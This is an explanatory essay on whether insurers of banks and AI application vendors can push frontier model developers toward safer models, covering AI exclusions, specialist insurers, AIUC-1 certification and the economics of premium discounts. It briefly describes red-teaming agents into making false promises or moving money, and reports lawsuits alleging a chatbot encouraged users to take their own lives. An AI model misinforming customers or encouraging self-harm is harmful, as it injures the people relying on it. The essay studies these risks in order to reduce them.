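# Can insurers of companies that use AI influence the developers of frontier models?

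## Who buys insurance against AI losses?

Insurance against AI losses pays when an artificial intelligence system causes harm or fails to work as intended. For example, a customer might sue over false information from a chatbot, or a job applicant might sue after a screening program wrongly rejects them. Most buyers are companies that use AI or build products on it. Few are frontier developers, the handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

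Insurers can change how their customers behave. A fire insurer may refuse to cover a factory without sprinklers, or charge it more, and some factories will install sprinklers as a result. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. But an insurer has this influence only over companies that want its policy, so this section starts with who buys which insurance.

### A bank, its chatbot and the companies behind it

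Suppose a bank buys a customer-service agent, a program that answers questions and carries out simple requests on people's accounts. The seller is an application vendor, a company that builds products on someone else's model. The vendor rents access to the model through a cloud reseller, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which gets it from a frontier developer. Upstream means towards the developer, and downstream means towards the bank and its customers. The bank is the deployer, meaning that it uses the system in its own business and answers to other people for the results.

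If a bank's AI agent wrongly tells a customer that she can skip two mortgage payments without penalty, she may fall into arrears and lose a refinancing deal. She would most likely sue the bank, because her contract is with the bank and she may never learn whose model wrote the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

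The bank can then try to recover its money from the vendor, the vendor from the reseller, and the reseller from the developer. How far a claim climbs depends on the contracts between them. Each company may also have an insurer, and which of its policies might pay depends on the kind of harm. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), a law firm's note for companies that buy insurance, matches several kinds of AI loss to policies. Applied to the bank, and with the mortgage case added, the matching looks roughly like this:

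| What goes wrong | Who claims | Policy that might pay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives wrong advice about a loan | The customer, against the bank; then perhaps the bank, against the vendor | The bank's professional liability policy; the vendor's technology errors-and-omissions (E&O) policy |
| The agent mishandles customers' voiceprints | Customers, against the bank | Cyber, technology E&O or commercial general liability (CGL) |
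| The bank exaggerates its AI's abilities to investors | Shareholders or regulators | Directors' and officers' (D&O) or cyber |
| The agent breaks down and business stops | Nobody sues; the bank loses income | Cyber or property |

Errors and omissions (E&O) policies cover mistakes in professional work or in a product such as software. Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, which most businesses carry, covers injuries to other people and damage to other people's property. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders. The developer's insurer would be involved only if companies passed a claim all the way up the supply chain to the developer, or if the customer sued the developer directly.

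### How an insurer sets its terms

Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a customer, at what price and on what conditions. The price is called the premium. The limit is the most that the insurer will pay, and the retention is the first part of a loss, which the customer pays. If a bank has a limit of $10 million above a retention of $1 million and loses $15 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the bank pays the other $5 million.

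To set a premium, an underwriter starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its likely size. A 1% chance each year of a $5 million claim gives an expected loss of $50,000 a year, to which the insurer adds its expenses, some profit and a margin for error. Insurers have decades of claims data for car accidents but very little for AI agents. If the underwriter can't tell whether the chance of that $5 million claim is 0.1% or 5%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. EconoFact, which publishes explainers on economic policy, gives the shortage of reliable data on incidents as one reason insurers doubt that they can cover large AI losses.

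Experience with cyber insurance helps less than one might expect. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 to see whether a standard cyber precaution would have reduced the harm. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that she found no such precaution for 329 of the incidents and only partial help for the other 28. A login check establishes who is using a system, and a software patch closes a known hole, but neither can establish that an AI agent's answer about a mortgage was right. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this finding, and incidents that reach the press are not a fair sample of the claims insurers would see, but the sampling alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

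### From silent cover to exclusions

A policy gives affirmative AI cover if it explicitly covers losses caused by AI, and an AI exclusion is wording that removes such losses from cover. Many policies have neither. Their general terms cover an injury or a mistake whether or not AI contributed to it, so the insurer may have to pay for AI losses that it never priced into the premium. Lawyers call this "silent AI". According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), traditional policies absorbed AI losses this way until recently.

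Lyons compares the current change to "silent cyber" some twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never considered. They added exclusions, and a market for dedicated cyber policies developed. He thinks the same thing is happening with AI, only faster, and that a real underwriting problem is behind it. A badly calibrated AI camera on a production line can pass an entire defective batch before anyone notices, leaving the insurer with thousands of identical claims where it would once have had a claim for one bad unit.

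In the United States much of the new wording comes from one place. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most CGL insurers build their policies. In July 2025 it published a set of optional forms on generative AI, which became available for use in policies in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes the three that have drawn most interest:

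- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. (Personal and advertising injury includes libel and some kinds of copying in advertisements.)
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products already sold and work already finished.

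The forms define generative AI broadly. The definition includes any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Cohen Seglias, *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*). The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) describes a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, CG 40 47 could remove cover for that claim.

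None of these three forms would affect the mortgage customer's claim, because they amend general liability policies and she lost money on bad advice. But the bank may still not be covered, since Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are also spreading through E&O policies. Some insurers have written their own exclusions. Hamilton Insurance Group has used wording that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, and the insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse notes that the wording lists ChatGPT and Midjourney among its examples.

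The best available count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that searched state regulators' records. Rosanes reports that the marketplace found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, against none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. The records count filings, and nobody has published a matching count of policies. An insurer that files one form in thirty states would presumably account for thirty records, and one record might apply to ten customers or ten thousand. Kenneally told Hinton that an insurer may file an exclusion and never use it. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them when Jergler asked in July. The count is also too low in that it leaves out insurers outside the "admitted" market, which don't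 file their policy wording with the states.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that a sweeping exclusion makes a policy harder to sell when every customer uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to cover the risk and charge extra. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions. Lam responds to such worries by arguing that without exclusions, an underwriter might refuse to insure the customer at all.

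The CG 40 47 exclusion applies in the same way whether the bank's agent runs on the most carefully tested model or the least. It therefore gives the bank a reason to use less generative AI or look for cover elsewhere, but no reason to prefer one developer to another. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, is concerned that companies will use less AI and proposes four policy measures to build a proper AI insurance market. Insurers could affect the choice of developer only by accepting AI risk and charging different customers different prices for it.

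### What is on sale

A few companies sell insurance against AI losses. Testudo, a start-up backed by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, sells liability cover to businesses whose generative AI causes harm. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026), of S&P Global, that Testudo can quote a price within an hour from broad facts about the customer's business, its application and its "base model provider". So at least one insurer already considers a customer's choice of model when it quotes a price. Lewin-Smith did not say how much that choice affects the price, though the size of the effect is what would matter to a developer. Testudo also scans American lawsuits to see where liability is arising, and works with customers to reduce it.

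The other well-known sellers mostly insure how well a product performs, or combine insurance with testing. Munich Re, a large company that insures other insurers, has backed AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018. The vendor promises its customer a certain accuracy, and Munich Re bears the cost if the product falls short. Armilla, a Toronto company that works with insurers at Lloyd's, assesses AI systems and arranges cover in case they later underperform. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, insures AI agents and ties the cover to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. The most likely customers for all three are deployers and application vendors, like the bank and its supplier in the example.

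It is a small market so far. Kenneally told Hinton that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies, and that many have lost cover they assumed their general liability or cyber policies gave them, often without notice. She describes the specialist products as "usually pretty narrow", with limits that can be low for the risk involved. In her view they mainly suit frequent losses of a bounded size. A smaller group of the incidents she studied involved deaths, or AI failures that hit many insured companies at once, and she thinks conventional kinds of insurance would find those hard to absorb. And for some buyers there is nothing to replace what an exclusion takes away. When ISO dealt with cyber risk in its general liability forms, Rosanes notes, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, whereas Trades Coverage found no separate AI product for building contractors in the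 admitted market. (It looked only at contractors, so a bank may do better.)

Such a thin market limits what insurers can ask for. A bank without AI cover doesn't fill in an AI insurer's questionnaire, so it has nothing from that insurer to pass on to its vendor.

### The developers' own insurance

In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. Another person put the amount significantly lower, and Reuters could not verify the report (Dey, 2025). All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in the lawsuits against it. For scale, a judge had just given preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with a group of authors, five times the higher figure for OpenAI's cover. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told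 the newspaper that insurers broadly lack enough capacity to cover companies that provide models.

OpenAI was considering ways to do without outside insurers. One was to set aside investors' money, of which it had raised about $60 billion by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Another was a captive, an insurance company owned by the company it insures. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which builds up a reserve and pays the parent's claims. Anthropic was reportedly putting some of its own funds towards settlements.

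A captive does little for regulation by insurance, because the parent sets its own terms. Buying reinsurance can restore some outside pressure, since the reinsurer may have its own conditions. The *Financial Times* reported only discussions of a captive at OpenAI. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes the growth of captives elsewhere in the industry, but those cover physical risks to data centres, so they are not evidence that a developer has put its liability for a model's behaviour into a captive.

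The clearest new information in 2026 came from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further warning that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. Lawyers write this part of a prospectus to warn of everything that could go wrong, so it is weak evidence of how much cover Anthropic holds. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) gives firmer evidence that its cover has limits, reporting that insurance did not pay all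 of the $1.5 billion settlement.

Anthropic can afford the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. The copyright settlement is a little over 1% of its cash on hand, and a policy of the size reported for OpenAI would be about another 0.2%. Anthropic can pay for most ordinary lawsuits itself, and it doubts that the whole insurance industry could pay for a catastrophe. A developer may want outside cover for losses between these extremes, but it is unlikely to be desperate for it.

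Developers still buy some insurance. Sellers notes that Anthropic's directors and officers (D&O) insurance costs are rising, so at least one kind of insurer deals with the company directly and could ask it questions. But D&O insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, such as a shareholder suit over a misleading statement. Its underwriters have good reason to ask what executives tell investors about safety, but less reason to ask how engineers test a model.

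So threatening to withhold a policy gives an insurer little influence over a developer that could manage without one. The insurer has more influence over the bank and the application vendor, which may not have enough money to cover their potential losses and are also the developer's paying customers. Insurers would have to influence frontier developers mainly through these customers, but this wouldn't cover people who use ChatGPT directly. Ross mentions several lawsuits alleging that the chatbot encouraged users to take their own lives. In cases like those, there may be no bank or vendor between the user and OpenAI whose insurer could ask for changes.

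## How could an insurer's demand reach a model developer?

The bank's insurer has no contract with the frontier developer whose model answers the bank's customers. It can set terms only for the bank, so its demands affect the developer only if the bank or its vendor then does something that matters to the developer. Most research on insurers' influence covers only their effect on the companies that buy the policies.

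### The dispute over regulation by insurance

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, is the best-known case for insurers as regulators. It argues that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do, because insurers know more about what causes losses and have to compete on price. If an insurer finds a precaution that costs a customer $1,000 and cuts expected claims by $3,000, it can require the precaution and lower the premium by $2,000, which leaves both $1,000 better off.

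Ben-Shahar and Logue list several tools insurers have besides the premium, including deductibles, private safety codes, advice and refusal to insure. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they note that car insurers often take 20% off the premium of an owner who installs Lojack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car easier to recover. They also point to evidence that workplaces became safer when workers' compensation insurers adjusted each employer's premium to its injury record, especially at larger firms.

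The standard objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else pays for the damage. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that most of what looks like regulation by insurers only reduces the carelessness that insurance itself causes. A deductible, for example, restores some of the lost caution, but the customer may still be no more careful than it would have been without a policy.

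*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) rightly compares an insured company with the same company facing lawsuits without insurance. Nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm by this measure, but there is disagreement about how often, by how much and under what conditions. Critics cite insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, and others that encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have extended these doubts to AI, drawing on the record of cyber insurance. Trout, who is more hopeful, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

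Both sides focus mainly on the policyholder. An employer can put a guard on its own machine when the insurer asks for one, but the bank can't retrain the developer's model. So even if Ben-Shahar and Logue are right about policyholders, and insurers make banks much more careful, developers might not be affected.

In the Cato Institute version, Ben-Shahar and Logue say that product liability insurers ask a manufacturer whether its parts contain dangerous inputs and whether the suppliers give warranties for them. They also suggest that an insurer protecting consumers against bad purchases could blacklist the worst sellers by refusing to cover anything bought from them. An AI insurer could in principle write a similar clause about a particular model.

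### Five links between the insurer and the developer

For an insurer's terms to change what a developer does, five things have to happen in order:

1. The insurer learns which model its customer uses and how risky that model is.
2. The insurer changes the price, the conditions or the availability of cover as a result.
3. The deployer changes what it buys, or what it demands from its suppliers.
4. The developer notices.
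5. The developer changes how it trains, tests, releases or supports its models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, relies partly on a sequence like this. If it becomes clearer who bears the risk of AI losses, the proposal argues, downstream businesses will have a financial reason to prefer audited models, which will give developers a reason to seek audits. But it treats the level of demand from insurers and business customers as uncertain, and it also recommends making audits a legal requirement. Any sequence this long calls for some caution, because if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

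The insurer may fail at the start because it can't separate the model's risk from the risk of the rest of the product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for an AI insurance market by staff of AIUC, insurers, brokers and research groups. It points out that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways. Much depends on the instructions, filters and data that the vendor adds. An agent that may only quote from the bank's approved documents is probably safer than one that answers freely, even if both use the same model.

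Still, models differ in ways that an insurer could price. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several developers' models. The results varied dramatically even though the models were about equally capable, which would matter to an insurer covering copyright claims. For wrong mortgage advice, it is harder to say how much of the risk comes from the model. Even after a loss, a claims adjuster without good logs often can't tell whether the model or the bank's configuration was at fault.

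Even an insurer that knows which model a customer uses may not take it into account when setting the premium. Trout (2026) observes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers can make money using crude measures of risk, such as a customer's size and industry. If insurers price AI risk the same way, a bank that moves to a safer model will pay the same premium. Because of moral hazard, insurance could then even reduce the demand for safer models that reaches developers. An uninsured bank would pay extra for a model that made fewer expensive mistakes, but it has less reason to do so once a policy covers those mistakes at a flat price.

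The insurer may also stop covering the developer's mistakes. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including outages and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They worry about correlated loss, where one fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Following this advice makes sense for an insurer's solvency, but an insurer that no longer pays when the model itself fails has little reason to press the bank about which model to buy. The bank would bear those losses, and might complain to the developer without the insurer's prompting.

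If the insurer does set a condition, the bank will probably look for the cheapest way to meet it, which may not involve the developer. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes that insurers require data checks, documentation, tests for bias, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and plans for responding to incidents. The bank and its vendor could do most of this themselves.

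Companies have received similar advice about losing cover. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) collects recommendations from industry figures to keep people in control of high-impact decisions, keep audit trails, maintain a list of the AI systems in use, manage risks from third parties and test models for bias. Only the advice about third parties clearly concerns suppliers. Having a person check every unusual mortgage answer, for example, may protect customers better than a new model would, but the developer doesn't have to do anything for a company to add that check.

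If the bank changes what it buys, the developer may not find out why. A vendor and a reseller are between them, and the developer may see only that one account is using the model less. That could also happen if the vendor moved some of its work to a rival for a lower price or faster answers. A written request that mentions the insurer's condition would be clearer, though a request from one mid-sized bank is easy to ignore.

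A developer that understands the request can still respond cheaply, for example by publishing a document that describes its existing tests or by adding a setting for business customers. Either could satisfy an underwriter without changing how the developer trains its models or decides whether to release them. The developer would need a financial reason to do anything more expensive.

### Contract terms, switching and shared standards

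Deployers can pressure a developer in three ways: by demanding contract terms, switching to another model, or requiring a standard that many other buyers also require.

Contract terms are the most specific route. Suppose the bank's insurer requires the bank to learn of any serious fault in the model within three days. The bank can't promise this unless its vendor promises the same, so it writes the requirement into the vendor's contract. The vendor then needs a matching promise from the reseller, and the reseller needs one from the developer. A term that a buyer accepts from one party and must then impose on another is called a flow-down term, although here it would pass from customer to supplier. If the term reached the developer, the developer would know exactly what the customer wanted. But any company along the way can refuse it. The vendor can also sign the bank's contract without a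 matching promise from the reseller and accept the risk of breaking it, in which case the insurer would get its clause without the developer hearing of it.

A vendor can switch to another model without the developer's agreement. A vendor whose product already connects to several models may be able to switch quickly, while one that has spent months adjusting its instructions to a single model will have to test everything again. Switching only helps, though, if another model is safer in the way the insurer cares about and still good enough at the job. If every available model makes the same kind of mistake at about the same rate, the insurer has no better model to recommend, and no developer loses business for failing to fix the problem.

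A developer is more likely to notice insurers' demands if the insurers adopt a common standard. Answering slightly different questionnaires from ten thousand deployers is a nuisance, but if all of them want the same certificate, the developer has a commercial reason to get it. It can also pass one audit and show the result to everyone. Property insurers helped to create such a system for electrical equipment when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894.

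However, the standard has to cover the developer. AIUC-1 was written for companies that build or use AI agents, and Trout and colleagues note that it has no controls for upstream model providers. A vendor could earn the certificate without the developer answering any questions. Certification may still put some indirect pressure on the developer, because the product has to pass performance tests, including tests for hallucinations. A vendor whose model hallucinates often might fail. It could then switch to a better model, but adding a filter to catch the false answers may well be easier.

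### What a discount is worth

In an invented example, a deployer spends $2 million a year on a frontier developer's model and $40,000 a year on AI cover. Its insurer offers 20% off the premium if the deployer uses a safer model, the same percentage as the Lojack discount. The deployer would save $8,000, which is 0.4% of its spending on the model. If a rival developer cut its price by 1%, the deployer could save $20,000 by switching, more than twice the saving from the insurer's offer.

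A larger discount helps only to a limited extent. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. The table applies those percentages to the invented deployer and to 10,000 like it.

| Discount for the safer model | Saving per deployer | Share of model spending | Saving across 10,000 deployers |
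|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8,000 | 0.4% | $80 million |
| 25%, as in cyber insurance | $10,000 | 0.5% | $100 million |
| 40%, as in nuclear insurance | $16,000 | 0.8% | $160 million |
| 100%, or free cover | $40,000 | 2% | $400 million |

Even the nuclear discount is worth less than a 1% cut in the model's price. The premium is so small compared with the cost of the model that the insurer would have to give back half the premium to match the rival's price cut.

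From the developer's side the total looks more interesting. With a 20% discount, 10,000 deployers would save $80 million a year between them, and the developer could try to collect some of that by charging more for the safer model. It couldn't collect more than $80 million on the strength of the discount, because a deployer asked to pay over $8,000 extra would do better to keep the ordinary model and pay the full premium. (A safer model also spares the deployer some losses that no policy pays for, such as lost customers. But the deployer would care about those without an insurer.)

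The developer probably wouldn't receive the full benefit of making its model safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models one developer that sells access to several competing companies. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. Each company then bargains with it over the access fee, decides how much to spend on making its own version safer, and competes for customers. Only the companies pay for accidents, but the developer can still gain from safety because it can charge them more for a model that causes fewer accidents. Since it gets only part of the benefit, it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. The paper considers routine errors rather than catastrophes and doesn't include insurers, but an insurance premium that depended on safety would presumably work like any other accident cost.

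If the developer and its customers split the $80 million evenly, the developer gets $40 million a year, or $4,000 from each deployer. It would then turn down a safety measure that costs $60 million a year, even though the measure saves its customers $80 million.

Whether a cheaper measure pays for itself depends a good deal on how its cost grows with the number of customers. A set of extra tests might cost $10 million a year however many customers the developer has. If the developer recovers $4,000 per deployer, the tests pay for themselves once 2,500 deployers receive the discount. A safety filter that checks every answer might instead add 1% to the cost of running the model. If running the model costs the developer half of what it charges, or $1 million per deployer, the filter adds $10,000 per deployer. The developer could recover at most $8,000 of that, so it would lose money on the filter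 however many customers it had.

So discounts could plausibly pay for testing, documentation and other work that a developer does once for all its customers, if enough deployers have AI cover and their insurers reward the same work. They are much less likely to pay for a precaution that makes every answer slower or more expensive. These figures also depend on rival developers not copying the measure. If all of them copied it, every model would qualify for the discount, and competition between developers would probably leave most of the saving with the deployers. The models would be safer, but a developer that expected this would have less reason to adopt the measure first.

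### When the insurer refuses cover

Refusing cover can have a much larger effect than offering a discount if the deployer needs insurance to do business. Trout and colleagues note that many companies' contracts require them to carry insurance, which lets insurers act as gatekeepers.

Suppose the invented deployer answers phone calls for hospitals that hire only insured contractors, and this work earns it $5 million a year. Its insurer now refuses to renew the policy unless the deployer moves to a model that has passed an outside audit. Moving would cost $500,000 in engineering and testing. A discount of $8,000 a year would take more than sixty years to repay that cost, but the income from keeping the hospital work would repay it in about five weeks.

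The developer also has more to lose. For each deployer that leaves, it loses $2 million a year in revenue, or $1 million after the cost of running the model. If 80 of the 10,000 left, the developer would lose $80 million a year after those costs, as much as it could have gained by capturing the entire discount. The insurer also has to decide only whether a model is acceptable, which is easier than estimating whether one model warrants a premium 10% or 20% lower than another.

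The refusal has to depend on which model the deployer uses, however. If the deployer can avoid the refusal by choosing an audited model, each developer has its own reason to get the audit. Riedenstein expects that if insurers withdraw from AI altogether, the industry will have a clear incentive to develop better safety standards, and the market will reward companies that adopt AI responsibly. That might happen eventually, but a general withdrawal, like a broad exclusion, gives no developer an advantage over the others. Every developer would want standards good enough to bring insurers back, but would prefer that its competitors do most of the expensive work.

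An insurer that refuses to cover companies using a popular model also loses business. If 40% of its potential customers use that model, it gives up 40% of its market, which a less demanding competitor can take. Insurers could avoid this by refusing together, but competition law limits what they may agree on. Trout and colleagues would prefer the pressure to come from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer that made certain checks a condition of its own cover could impose them on many insurers at once, which would make it harder for the deployer to find an insurer that didn't require them.

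## What do insurers ask about the model behind a product?

Before quoting a price to insure the bank's customer-service agent, an underwriter could ask which model and version it uses, what checks the vendor made on its supplier, what protection the vendor's supply contract provides, and what results any tests produced.

Testudo asks for at least the "base model provider". But there is no clear public example of an insurer that charges customers less for using one developer's model rather than another's, or that turns them away because of the model they use. Even Hamilton's exclusion, which names ChatGPT and Midjourney, applies to all generative AI.

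The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that no insurer does this, because insurers have good reason to keep their pricing formulas from competitors. Testudo also asks about the provider, which would be odd if the answer never changed a quote.

### How AIUC certifies an agent

AIUC has published its questions in detail. The requirements of its standard, AIUC-1, accompany its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The 51 requirements are grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

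AIUC certifies a particular agent, not the model underneath it. Lovable, which makes a coding agent, announced its certificate in August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that the certificate comes with cover from Lloyd's, which protects customers against the failures the standard aims to prevent. AIUC had already issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. That policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

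To certify an agent, AIUC first compares the vendor's existing practices with the standard and quotes a price. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC then checks the vendor's safeguards. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, describes this as a review of the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC itself red-teams the agent, which means testing it with thousands of prompts written to make it misbehave. The vendor fixes what it can, AIUC tests the agent again, and if the results are good enough, AIUC issues a certificate that lasts a year.

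The standard also requires outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. They look for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, hallucinations and unauthorised actions. A tester might try to make the bank's agent promise a mortgage holiday that the bank doesn't offer, or move money out of somebody else's account. Repeating the tests makes sense because the product changes and attackers find new methods.

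AIUC's launch announcement tied the price and availability of cover to audit results, with better terms for safer systems. Its founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, explained how this pricing works in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Red-teaming estimates how often and how badly an agent fails, and insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, so they can set a price even without a history of claims. Policies usually run for a year, though, so a poor result in one quarter might not affect the premium until renewal.

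The vendor has a good deal of control over the audit. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses the auditor. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

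### What the standard asks about the developer

The main requirement about suppliers, E006, calls for "AI vendor due diligence processes for foundation and upstream model providers", covering data handling, personal information, security and compliance. The vendor must set criteria, assess each provider against them and keep records. As evidence, it might show that it reviewed a provider's certificates or contacted references.

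A vendor could probably do most of this from documents on the developer's website. The topics are the same as for any large software purchase. E006 doesn't mention how often the model hallucinates, whether it deceives people, or how the developer decides that a model is safe to release. It also sets no minimum score, so a vendor that gave a provider poor marks but approved it would still seem to meet the requirement.

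Requirements F001 and F002 relate more closely to the developer's own work. They cover misuse of an agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under each, the standard calls for the developer's test results on the dangerous capability and on the safeguards against it. A vendor can't produce those results itself, but leading developers already publish them when they release a model, so requesting them changes little. The request could matter if a vendor uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the model's developer has published no such tests. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in this part of the standard.

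The table shows the requirements that bear most on the model, and how little they ask of its developer.

| Requirement | What the vendor can show | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on model providers (E006) | A scored assessment and a decision to approve | Nothing new, if its policies and certificates are public |
| Safeguards against copyright infringement (A007) | The provider's contractual protection or filters | Nothing new, if its usual terms include these |
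| Approval of major changes, including the choice of model (E004) | A sign-off by the person responsible | Nothing |
| Guardrails against cyber and weapons misuse (F001, F002) | The developer's test results | Test for these dangers and release the results |
| Outside tests for hallucinations (D002) | Quarterly results for the whole agent | Nothing, unless the vendor demands a better model |

So E006 is paperwork for the vendor. The practical reason is that paperwork is roughly what a vendor can get from its model provider. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech Sourcing* (2026), a law firm's note for technology buyers, warns that vendors often can't pass strict audit and compliance duties on to model providers. It recommends that buyers who can't get audit rights settle for reports and attestations from the model provider.

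An insurer could easily write a stricter requirement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) already explain how to audit companies that develop and train models, and an insurer could require vendors to use only models that have passed such an audit. But if few developers had agreed to be audited, the insurer would have few customers left.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the model alone can't establish whether a company has set up its own agent safely. That is right, but a test of the company's agent may miss a rare fault in the model that thousands of other companies share. AIUC accepts that both the model and the agent need attention. It recommends consistent disclosures from model providers, notice of changes, and pooled assurance, in which many customers rely on one review. However, it presents these as work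 for authorities and industry, and AIUC-1 doesn't impose them on developers.

### Why AIUC starts with application vendors

Kvist and Dattani expect that vendors' main reason to become safer will be to win sales. A bank considering an AI agent sends the vendor a long list of questions, and sometimes it doesn't buy because the answers leave too much doubt. A vendor with a certificate and an insurance policy can answer most of the questions at once. It pays a five- or six-figure sum each year for the certificate and hopes to win contracts sooner. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, said the founder of Tasklet wanted insurance if only to reassure large customers. Tasklet, an agent start-up, sponsored the episode.

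Like the hospital work in the previous section, such a contract could be worth far more to a vendor than a discount on its premium. If banks required certificates, vendors would work hard to get them.

But most of what they do wouldn't involve the developer. Kvist said that AIUC's first round of tests sometimes finds failure rates of up to 25% on certain kinds of attack, and that the vendor's fixes often reduce such rates by 90%, which would bring 25% down to 2.5%. The fixes he mentioned were monitoring, content moderation and filters that check answers against source documents. If they do remove 90% of failures, the insurer gets most of the improvement it wanted without the developer changing the model.

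That figure probably overstates how well the fixes work, because it comes from a vendor that has just seen the attacks. Labenz brought up *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper in which human attackers got past every defence they faced once they could adapt to it. Kvist agreed that no test is conclusive and said the quarterly rounds would add new attacks. Still, an insurer can cover an agent that people can break if its failures are rare and cheap enough to price.

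The founders gave several reasons for beginning with vendors. Dattani said vendors don't have enough money to make large promises on their own, and that they were building and deploying agents more than the model developers were. Kvist added that vendors promise more. A customer-support vendor may tell a bank that its agent will resolve a stated share of enquiries, while the Claude chat app makes no specific promise about the accuracy of its answers. Agents also tend to cause many fairly small losses, and insurers can learn from these before they take on larger ones. Kvist described starting with losses in the millions and eventually reaching the tens of billions.

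These are sensible reasons for a start-up to begin there, and they also suggest that AIUC could stay there for some time. A frontier developer can pay for most of its own losses and promises its users less. Its worst failures also belong near the top of Kvist's ladder, where insurers have the least experience.

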